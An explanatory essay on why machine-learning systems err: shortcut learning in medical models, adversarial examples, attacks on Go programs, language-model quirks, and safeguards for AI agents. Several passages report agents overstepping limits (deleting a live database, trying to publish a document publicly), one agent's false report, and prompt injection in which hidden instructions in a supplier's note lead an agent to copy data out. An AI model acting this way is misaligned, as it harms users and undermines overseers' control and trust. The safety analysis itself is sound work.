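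The project's neural network was its most accurate model. On one set of patients it had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers assumed that the network had also learned the asthma rule, though they had no way to inspect it. They could have fixed that error, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned.

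Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on 14,199 of the patients. It computes the risk as a sum of separate terms:

g(risk) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here g converts a probability into a score, β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features. A doctor can look at any curve and redraw it. The model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. It had learned the asthma rule again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because those patients get care sooner. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, nobody had suspected the chest-pain pattern in the 1990s, because the rule-learning program had produced no rule about it.

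In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana added that the uncorrected model is a good one for health insurers, who want to know how patients fare under the care they actually get. The asthma rule becomes a dangerous mistake only when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

### The X-ray marker

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 percent of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 percent at the NIH.

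A network trained to detect pneumonia in images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was also much lower within each hospital, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. Networks trained on just one of the hospitals did about as well on new images from that hospital, at 0.802 and 0.750 respectively. Adding the second hospital's images therefore hardly improved the network's ability to detect pneumonia within either hospital, but it made an image's origin useful for predicting pneumonia.

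A rule that always rates Mount Sinai images as more likely to show pneumonia than NIH images would score well using only the hospital. About 92 percent of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 percent of the others came from the NIH. If one image of each kind is picked at random, the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH in 73 percent of pairs, and the rule ranks these correctly. In another 25 percent, both images come from the same hospital, and guessing ranks half of those correctly. This gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

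The researchers trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 percent of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It relied heavily on a metal marker that technicians place beside the patient, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

To check that networks use the difference, the researchers built five training sets. Each had 10,000 patients from each hospital, and 5 percent of its patients had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

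| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks that scored highest on the usual test scored lowest in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the split caused the problem, although Indiana's figures are imprecise because it had only 39 pneumonia cases. The natural difference between the hospitals came partly from labelling, since an image from Mount Sinai was labelled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

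The hospital can be a reasonable clue. A doctor who knows that an X-ray comes from a ward full of very sick patients will also look harder for pneumonia. But the doctor would drop that assumption in Indiana and go back to looking at the lungs.

### Adversarial examples

The hospital shortcut arose by accident, whereas an adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model err. In the best-known one, from a 2014 paper by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, a network recognised a picture of a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. After a change too faint to see, it classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

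Their explanation starts with a simple linear model, which multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker may change each input by at most ε. The most effective attack raises every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every input that has a negative weight by ε, so that all the changes push the score the same way. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score moves by

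ε × m × n

A picture can have 100,000 inputs. If the average weight size is 0.02 and each input changes by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 0.01 × 0.02 × 100,000 = 20. Many classifiers turn the score into a probability, and a rise of 20 can take the probability of an answer from 0.01 percent to 99.99 percent. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the score by only about 0.06. A model can therefore cope well with ordinary noise and still fail on a deliberate change no larger than the noise.

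Real networks are not linear, but developers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because those are easier to train. The argument explains how a tiny change can have a large effect, but not why the network gives weight to patterns that people cannot see.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered an answer in their 2019 paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They took small photographs in ten categories, such as dogs and ships, and chose a new category for each at random. They then altered each photograph slightly until a network put it in the new category, and changed the label to match. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled, with dogs called ships and ships called frogs. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got about 63 percent right, where guessing would get 10 percent.

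Nothing in the pile except the faint alteration matched the labels, so the fresh network could learn to recognise real ships only if they contain the same faint patterns. The features that attackers exploit can therefore help identify what is in real photographs. A network that uses them is doing what its training rewards, and training on more photographs of the same kind will reinforce them. This also helps explain why an attack on one network often works on another, since both have learned the same patterns.

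It is harder to call the features "wrong" when a network relies on faint patterns in ship photographs. They are wrong in the sense that people don't see them and don't want a decision to rest on them. But they may be reliable nearly everywhere except where someone tampers with them, whereas a hospital's metal marker predicts pneumonia only in certain hospitals.

### Go

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The strongest freely available Go program, KataGo, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker practised against fixed copies of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training the attacker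 took about 14 percent as much computing power as training KataGo.

Go programs look ahead before each move, and researchers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions considered. The attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, but it won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games.

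The attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent until about one move before it loses the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method by studying the attacker's games, then won more than 90 percent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a lead with which a professional would beat anyone.

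KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The old attacker soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers against this defence and two others. In one, attacker and defender took turns to improve over nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Attacks usually work less well when the defender searches more. The 27 percent in the table comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), an account of the same research.

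| Defender | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
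| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences stopped the attacks, although some made them harder to carry out. The new rings look much like the old ones to a person and are no harder to handle, but each defender had learned to recognise only the versions it had practised against. KataGo's developer had suspected that convolutional networks judge a group's safety piece by piece and fail to keep track of large rings. The transformer also lost, which suggests that the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in training programs on games against themselves.

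The "gift" attack is good evidence that adding facts doesn't remove such errors. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could take some back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids that. It makes this mistake even though it trained under the rule and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

On the other hand, people had played and studied with KataGo for about three years before anyone published the ring attack, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used the attack in that time. A weakness that only a determined opponent can find may hardly matter where there are no opponents, but an agent with a wallet and a public account, like Lobstar Wilde, has many.

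### Likely answers and tokens

Language models have weaknesses that follow from predicting text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages encoded by shifting every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51 percent of the time when the decoded message was a likely sentence, but only 13 percent of the time when it was an unlikely string of words, although the procedure is the same. GPT-4 also did much better with a shift of 13 places, which is common on internet forums, than with rarer shifts.

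Bayes' rule shows how this can happen:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right is how well the question fits the answer, and the second is how common the answer is in general. Suppose the model processes the coded letters imperfectly, so that they favour the correct but odd sentence by only 20 to 1. If a more ordinary sentence is 100 times as common in text, the model will prefer the ordinary one by 5 to 1. This is sensible for predicting text but a mistake for decoding, where the letters alone determine the answer and the second factor should have no influence. The car-wash question may cause a similar error, since advice about short distances nearly always favours walking.

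Other errors come from the way software prepares text for a model, which is to cut it into chunks called tokens and replace each with a number. A token can be a whole word or part of one. One common system splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives three numbers instead of letters, so it can spell the word only if it has learned which letters each token contains. In 2024 many chatbots said that "strawberry" has two r's, where a child who can spell the word would count three. This error is weak evidence about common sense, and a model can usually avoid it by writing the word out letter by letter before counting.

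Models that reason before answering do this routinely, which reduces both problems. When McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, it decoded 92 percent of the most likely messages and 47 percent of the least likely. It did far better than GPT-4, but the gap between likely and unlikely answers remained.

Wrong features are a much less certain explanation for the blunders of agents. Researchers could show what went wrong with the X-rays because they could change the share of pneumonia cases at each hospital in the training data. Nobody outside Anthropic can run that kind of test on the model that deleted PocketOS's database. A habit of removing whatever blocks a task would fit the case, but so would several other explanations.

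### Remedies

If a model has learned a coincidence, the obvious remedy is to train it on data in which the coincidence does not hold. Wider data clearly helped CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021 and trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the web. On the standard ImageNet test, CLIP and an older network trained only on ImageNet's own photographs each scored 76 percent. On photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places, CLIP scored 72 percent and the older network 33 percent.

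Training on captioned images gave CLIP a new shortcut. Captions often repeat the words visible in a picture, so CLIP learned to read text in images. When OpenAI researchers stuck a paper label saying "iPod" on an apple, CLIP called the apple an iPod with 99.7 percent confidence. Geirhos and colleagues had warned in 2020 that shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude. In Zech and colleagues' experiment, adding images from a second hospital created the opportunity for a shortcut.

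Developers can train a model to ignore a coincidence, but only if someone has already noticed it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) did this with the direction from which an X-ray is taken. Hospitals often X-ray very sick patients from the front, in bed, so the direction can indicate how ill someone is. A model that could not use the direction did better on X-rays from other hospitals than one trained in the usual way.

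Adversarial training adds attacked examples, with correct labels, to the training data. On the ten-category photographs that Ilyas and colleagues used, an ordinary network gets almost nothing right if an attacker may change each pixel by about 3 percent of its range. Aleksander Madry and colleagues raised accuracy under this attack to 46 percent in 2018, and by 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had reached about 74 percent with a network that got about 94 percent of unaltered pictures right. This progress took six years and an enormous amount of computing power, and it was measured only on tiny pictures and against one precisely defined kind of attack. In Go, Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. New attacks were harder to defend against, and finding them took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender to resist them.

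A newer remedy tries to change which things a model treats as alike. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2025, in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They used about 4.7 million answers to a simple task, in which people look at three pictures and pick the odd one out. Shown a green lizard, a lettuce and an elephant, most people would pick the lettuce, but a model that relies on colour might pick the elephant. The method has three steps:

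1. The researchers adjusted an existing vision model until its choices resembled people's.
2. They had this "teacher" make the same kind of choice for a far larger collection of pictures.
3. They trained other vision models to reproduce the teacher's judgments.

The retrained models agreed with people more often, including on new comparisons, learned new categories from fewer examples, and coped better with several kinds of distribution shift. This is encouraging because nobody had to list the shortcuts in advance. But the method covers only what people can judge by looking at pictures. Nobody has collected millions of judgments about which bank transfers or file deletions resemble each other, and a model with humanlike categories could still choose a bad action. People may not always be the right standard either. Geirhos and colleagues point out that in medicine one may want a system to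 do better than people.

Correcting a model's output afterwards, as Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates did for skin lesions, worked less well on their other data. It removed only 12.6 percent of the dangerous errors on prostate tissue and 7.7 percent of the confusions between cats and dogs. The skin images in the test were a random sample of the collection used in training, whereas the animal pictures in the test came from the web and not from the animal training collection. The tasks differ in other ways too, but a corrector that learns from a model's past errors could easily suffer from distribution shift itself. The corrector also raised false alarms, as between 49 and 66 percent of the answers it flagged as errors were wrong.

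### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

The best vision models now recognise common objects in clear photographs at least as well as people do. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on blurred, faded or noisy pictures. They ranked the distortions by how much each lowered people's accuracy, so that they could compare difficulty across different kinds of distortion. Models usually beat people on nearly clear pictures, but people often did better when the blur was strong.

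Models trained on both pictures and text erred most like people across the range. Even so, none matched the error consistency, or overlap in which pictures they got wrong, that people have with one another. The distortions are the kind that bad weather or a cheap camera might produce, and nobody designed them to fool a particular model, so they provide little evidence about deliberate attacks.

Language models handle rewording much better than they did a few years ago, but irrelevant text can still cause errors. In 2025 Meghana Rajeev and colleagues added unrelated sentences to mathematics problems, such as the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. A person would find the sentence odd and carry on with the problem. The additions made DeepSeek-R1, then one of the leading reasoning models, about three times as likely to give a wrong answer, although it still got the great majority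 right.

Deliberate attacks are more successful. In October 2025, researchers including Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini tested 12 published defences against attempts to make a language model break its rules or obey instructions hidden in a document. In their original published tests, most of these defences had stopped almost every attack. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, as Tseng and colleagues had done in Go, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

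## The view that the fault lies in how systems are deployed

Attackers still get past most published defences, which would not surprise a safety engineer. Safety engineers assume that every part of a machine will sometimes fail, so they design the rest to limit the harm. On this view, the main fault in the Lobstar Wilde case lay in the wallet, which let an agent that talked to strangers send the wallet's entire contents in one step. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, takes the same approach to software that learns. It concludes that machine vision will never be perfect and that designers have to allow for its errors elsewhere in the system.

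### Accidents in which no part fails

Nancy Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water into its condenser. The programmers had instructions to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if anything went wrong in the plant. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added catalyst, when it had only begun to increase the flow of water. The computer sounded the alarm and left the water flow low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

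A human operator would hardly have stopped turning up the water because a gearbox was low on oil. Yet every part of the plant, including the software, met its specification. Leveson, an engineer at MIT, concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its individual parts. Engineers can measure how reliably a valve opens, but they cannot tell whether it is safe without knowing what it is connected to.

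Her method, called STAMP, starts from the losses that people want to prevent. Analysts turn each loss into a constraint on what the system may do, such as "cooling must keep pace with the reaction". They then ask which machine or person enforces the constraint, what information the enforcer receives, and how enforcement could fail. At PocketOS, the constraint was that work on the test system must not destroy live data, and nothing enforced it.

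Leveson distrusts the search for a single root cause. In 1995 a pilot on an American Airlines jet approaching Cali, Colombia, typed "R" into the flight computer. He meant a radio beacon called Rozo, which his chart labelled R, but the computer used that letter for a beacon near Bogotá and turned the plane towards the mountains. Investigators could blame the pilot, the chart, the computer's display or the airline's training, and any of these would explain the crash. Leveson thinks investigators often stop once they have found someone to blame. One who writes that an AI system lacked common sense may have stopped too early too. But blaming the deployment is also a choice, and if a company repairs only one interface, the model can still make the same error through another.

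Missy Cummings, an engineer who advised the US highway-safety agency, applies similar reasoning to cars. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), she links automotive AI to at least 25 deaths in the United States and complains that neither industry nor government understands the technology. In a set of slides, *Deploying AI*, she writes that "human errors in operation get replaced with human errors in coding". Uber made such an error when it failed to allow for pedestrians away from crosswalks. Cummings also warns that the failures can be surprising, and that developers need to understand a system's effects on everything around it.

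Safety researchers disagree about whether adding controls helps. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that safety devices make a complex system more complex, which creates new ways for it to fail. Leveson herself reports that when NASA tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem in flight came from the code that managed the two versions. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) follows her answer to Perrow that a control reduces risk if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model. A redesign that removes the hazard is best, because it also makes the system simpler.

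### What each safeguard stops

For an agent, the simplest such redesign is to give it access only to what its task requires. An agent without a password for the live database cannot delete that database, whatever goes wrong inside the model. Narrow permissions stop errors that affect things outside the task, but not errors within it, since an agent that tidies an inbox needs permission to delete emails. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that did more than anyone had asked while staying within their permissions.

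A spending limit caps the loss from an error without preventing the error. With a limit of $500 a day, Lobstar Wilde could have lost no more than $500 that day. Such a limit would have done less for Claudius, which lost money on many small sales. Whoever sets a limit also needs to account for every copy of the agent. If 10,000 people run the same agent with a limit of $100 each, an error that affects all the copies at once can cost $1 million.

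Reversible actions protect against errors that somebody notices in time. Crypto.com did not notice its mistaken refund until an audit about seven months later, and by then the customer had spent part of the money. Backups protect against lost data if the agent cannot reach them and staff have checked that they work. But neither safeguard helps much with a leak. Anthropic reports that when an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the document on a public website. An automatic check blocked the attempt, but if the page had gone up, deleting it would not have removed any copies that strangers had made.

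Software can also ask a person to confirm a destructive step, which stops errors that the person can recognise from the request. The rule requiring confirmation has to be enforced outside the model. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, points out that nothing in OpenClaw treated Summer Yue's instruction to wait for approval as a lasting constraint.

A final safeguard is an independent check of the outcome. A program could reject any price below what a shop paid for the goods, or count the records in a database before and after a change. The check should not rely on the agent's report, which was false in the Replit case, and it has to cover side effects as well as whether the original problem is fixed. Huang describes a Google DeepMind proposal that people should delegate a task only if software can verify the outcome automatically. This would rule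 out much of what people want from agents, such as managing an inbox, because few people could write down every property of a well-kept one.

### Asking more than once

Schneier and Sanders's suggestion of asking a model the same question repeatedly is a cheap form of independent check, but it works only if the answers really are independent. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question three times, and each answer has a probability p = 0.1 of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or three of the answers are wrong, which has a probability of

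3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

If three answers are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, majority voting reduces the error rate to 2.8 percent. If all three share the same errors, the rate stays at 10 percent. In a mixed case, all three might be wrong for a shared reason on 5 percent of questions, while the remaining errors are independent. If each answer is still wrong 10 percent of the time overall, the majority is wrong about 5.8 percent of the time. Most of those errors are shared, and more votes would not remove them.

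Voting works best against errors that come from chance, such as the randomness in how a language model picks its next word. Three copies of Lobstar Wilde would have read the same conversation, with the same facts missing, and might well have drawn the same conclusion about the balance. Using different models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Leveson similarly argues that duplicating components in older software protects poorly against accidents.

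### A second model that looks for non-human errors

Instead of asking again, a developer can train another model to recognise bad answers. The corrector that Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates built for photographs of skin lesions works as follows:

1. The original classifier assigns a probability to each of seven conditions, four benign and three malignant.
2. A second model looks at these seven numbers and predicts whether the classifier's answer is wrong.
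3. If it predicts an error, a third model predicts whether the error is human-like, meaning that the true condition is in the same category, or non-human.
4. The software leaves a human-like error alone. For a non-human one, it switches to the most probable condition in the other category.

For example, the classifier might score the diagnosis "harmless mole" at 0.45 and melanoma at 0.35, with the rest spread over the other conditions. If the added models flag a non-human error, the answer changes to melanoma. Both added models learned from the classifier's results on its training images, and together they take about a tenth of a millisecond per image.

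The 34 percent fall in non-human errors on the skin images came entirely from fewer false alarms. Across 1,512 test images, the number of benign lesions labelled malignant fell from 153 to 75, while malignant lesions labelled benign rose from 67 to 70. Most patients would care more about the missed malignant lesions. In the prostate results, missed cancers did fall, from 136 to 115.

A simpler method did almost as well on the skin images. A classifier trained only to separate benign from malignant was right 89.4 percent of the time, compared with 90.4 percent for the full system. The difference is about 15 images and could be due to chance. The added models also receive only the classifier's probabilities, not the picture, so they have little information for correcting the classifier when it gives a wrong answer a high probability.

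The method is harder to apply to agents. A benign diagnosis has an obvious alternative, but a bank transfer has no opposite that the software could choose instead. A model that detected a strange transfer could still block it or ask a person.

### Why people approve harmful steps

A person can approve every step and still get a result they had forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the file name looks ordinary, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

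Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four displays. The most detailed display quoted the original instruction and stated the combined effect, for example that the attachment came from the full invoices.

| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
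|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance, because only 20 people saw each. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either display. In real use, harmful requests are much rarer than one in two, so people have less reason to look closely.

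A larger experiment suggests that people pay little attention to the requests they approve. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, it replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

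Anthropic sells the checker and used these results to justify turning it on by default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. But the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit. Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97 percent of requests for individual actions, though most of those are probably harmless. They reject 39 percent of Claude's plans, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than a command, or because plans more often need changing.

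The checker has weaknesses of its own. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as a language model that sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision. An early version missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, so it lacked the same ordinary judgement about people's wishes as the agent. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up some proposed changes as permission to overwrite a project's history.

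People who tire of approving an agent's requests often turn the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Weak human review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the agent's actions had been approved automatically. This fits Leveson's view that safety measures tend to decay when people are under pressure to work faster or more cheaply. Before the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, for example, the plant's owners had cut staff, put off maintenance and removed the refrigeration.

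One remedy is to ask people for approval less often. A sandbox is a closed-off area where an agent can work without reaching anything outside, so most of its actions need no approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing reduced approval requests by 84 percent. If the remaining requests concern only irreversible steps, people may read them more carefully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also suggests rotating reviewers between tasks, as casinos do with dealers.

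### Errors that nobody foresaw

The main objection to relying on safeguards is that designers cannot foresee absurd errors. Nobody at PocketOS, for example, wrote a rule against erasing a disk to fix a login problem. Brachman and Levesque argue that nobody can collect enough examples of the unexpected to train a system on, and the same seems to apply to safeguards.

Safety engineers reply that designers can limit consequences without predicting their cause. A daily spending limit would have stopped most of the Lobstar Wilde transfer whether the cause was lost memory, a misplaced decimal point or a publicity stunt. A 48-hour delay protects a disk from a confused agent, a tired engineer or a thief. The reply is strong for money and data, where designers can list the worst outcomes fairly easily even if they cannot list every way to reach them. They still have to think of those outcomes and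 set limits that leave the agent able to do its job. When Hossain and colleagues let a program block suspicious actions, one agent's harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, and it completed 100 harmless tasks instead of 104. When the program had incomplete records and blocked whatever it could not verify, the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 77 percent.

The reply is much weaker in surgery, because a correct cut and a fatal one may be millimetres apart and neither can be undone. Software could stop a robot from bringing an instrument close to the carotid artery, but it would need accurate data on the instrument's position, and plaintiffs in the TruDi lawsuits allege errors in that data. A separate sensor would help if its errors had different causes from those of the first.

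In driving, no action is always safe. A car limited to walking pace would rarely kill anyone, but few people would pay to ride in it. Uber's one-second delay was meant to prevent needless hard braking, but it also postponed necessary braking. The Cruise car should have stayed still after hitting the pedestrian, yet driverless cars that stopped when their software could not handle a situation have blocked fire engines in San Francisco. The National Academies recommend that a car slow down and gather more information when it cannot identify an object. That works only if the software can detect when its identification is uncertain, and the Academies warn that programs for detecting unfamiliar objects are unreliable too.

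Human drivers may be unable to take over when they are supposed to. MITRE's *The Cult of AI* notes that people pay less attention to the road as automation increases, and that drivers overestimate how quickly they can respond to rare events. If neither a limit nor a person can contain an error, a company can reduce the harm only by making the software err less often or by using it less. Schneier and Sanders favour restricting AI to decisions that suit its abilities, much as employers avoid putting erratic people in charge. This restriction would itself cause harm if the software would, on average, injure fewer people than the surgeons and drivers it replaced.

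## Whether machine errors really differ from human ones

Schneier and Sanders would restrict AI partly because its mistakes are unlike people's. But people also remove the wrong organ and send large sums to the wrong account. A few anecdotes cannot show how human and machine errors compare in general, so researchers have tested people and machines on the same items to see whether they fail on the same ones. Most of these comparisons use pictures, and far fewer cover reasoning.

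### Error consistency

Two good observers will agree most of the time even if they have nothing else in common, because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, allowed for this with a measure called error consistency. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare people who rate the same things:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

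Two observers agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The value of κ is 1 if they always fail on the same items, about 0 if their errors overlap only by chance, and negative if they tend to fail on different items.

Suppose two people each get 80 out of 100 pictures right. By chance, both would be right on 64 pictures and both wrong on 4, so they would agree on 68. If they actually agree on 76, κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. In that case both are wrong on 8 pictures, twice as many as chance would produce.

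Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ as the share of answers that one of two equally accurate observers would have to copy from the other to produce the same overlap. In the example, someone who copied 25 answers and gave the other 75 independently would agree with the other observer on 25 + 0.68 × 75 = 76 pictures.

The measure ignores which wrong answer was given. If a person takes a Chihuahua for a miniature pinscher and a classifier takes it for an Abyssinian cat, they count as agreeing because both are wrong. The measure is also hard to interpret when accuracies differ. If one observer never errs and the other sometimes does, κ is 0, so a perfect machine would score the same as one whose errors were unrelated to people's.

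### People and image networks

Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with 16 networks trained on ImageNet photographs. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The pictures included 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes and 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The researchers also used ordinary photographs, but had answers from only two people for those.

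The table gives the average κ for the pictures with conflicting shapes and textures. ResNet-50 is a standard image network, and AlexNet is a much simpler one from 2012. CORnet-S, which was modelled on the brain, then led a ranking of networks by resemblance to primate vision.

| Observers compared | κ |
|---|---:|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
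| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

The brain-like network failed on much the same pictures as the standard one, but its errors overlapped with people's barely more than expected by chance. Networks that scored higher on ImageNet made errors more like people's on silhouettes, but less like people's on ordinary photographs.

Differences in accuracy explain part of the gap. People identified 75 percent of the silhouettes, while the networks averaged 54 percent. At those accuracies, κ between a person and a network cannot exceed about 0.56, even if the network fails on every silhouette the person gets wrong, whereas κ between two equally accurate people could reach 1.

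In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Wichmann, Brendel and others tested 52 networks on 17 kinds of distorted picture. The best networks were now more accurate than people on most kinds of distortion, but they still failed on different pictures from the ones people did. Networks trained on ten to a thousand times as many images often came closer to people, which gives some support to the view that more data will help.

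Klein and colleagues checked how much of this could be due to chance. They recalculated κ on thousands of new sets of the same size, each drawn at random from the original pictures with repeats allowed, to see how much the result depends on which pictures are in the test. The gap between people and machines remained, but many of the differences between networks could be due to chance. In a popular ranking that uses these data, any of the top ten networks could have been the second most humanlike. A single κ from 400 pictures is uncertain over a range of about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines. Klein and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 pictures.

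Xu and colleagues used the same pictures and human answers in 2026, so their study is not independent evidence of the gap. To rank the distortions by their difficulty for people, they gave each of 65 combinations of distortion and strength a score:

Δ = (average accuracy when distorted − average accuracy when clear) / spread of accuracies when clear

Before the calculation, they transformed the accuracies to stretch the scale near 0 and 100 percent. They then sorted the combinations into four groups by difficulty and left out the hardest group, where people were only guessing.

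They also measured how often two observers who are both wrong choose the same wrong label, which κ leaves out. On moderately distorted pictures, several models came close to people on this measure. A distortion that makes one object look like another to people often has the same effect on a model. But people agreed with one another more than with almost any model about which pictures were hard.

Again, greater accuracy did not reliably mean more humanlike errors. Transformers were often more accurate than convolutional networks, yet their errors on moderately distorted pictures were less like people's. On strongly distorted pictures, the transformers' errors were more like people's, and the κ between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero under heavy blur or noise. Only four people judged each combination, so Klein and colleagues' warning about rankings applies here too.

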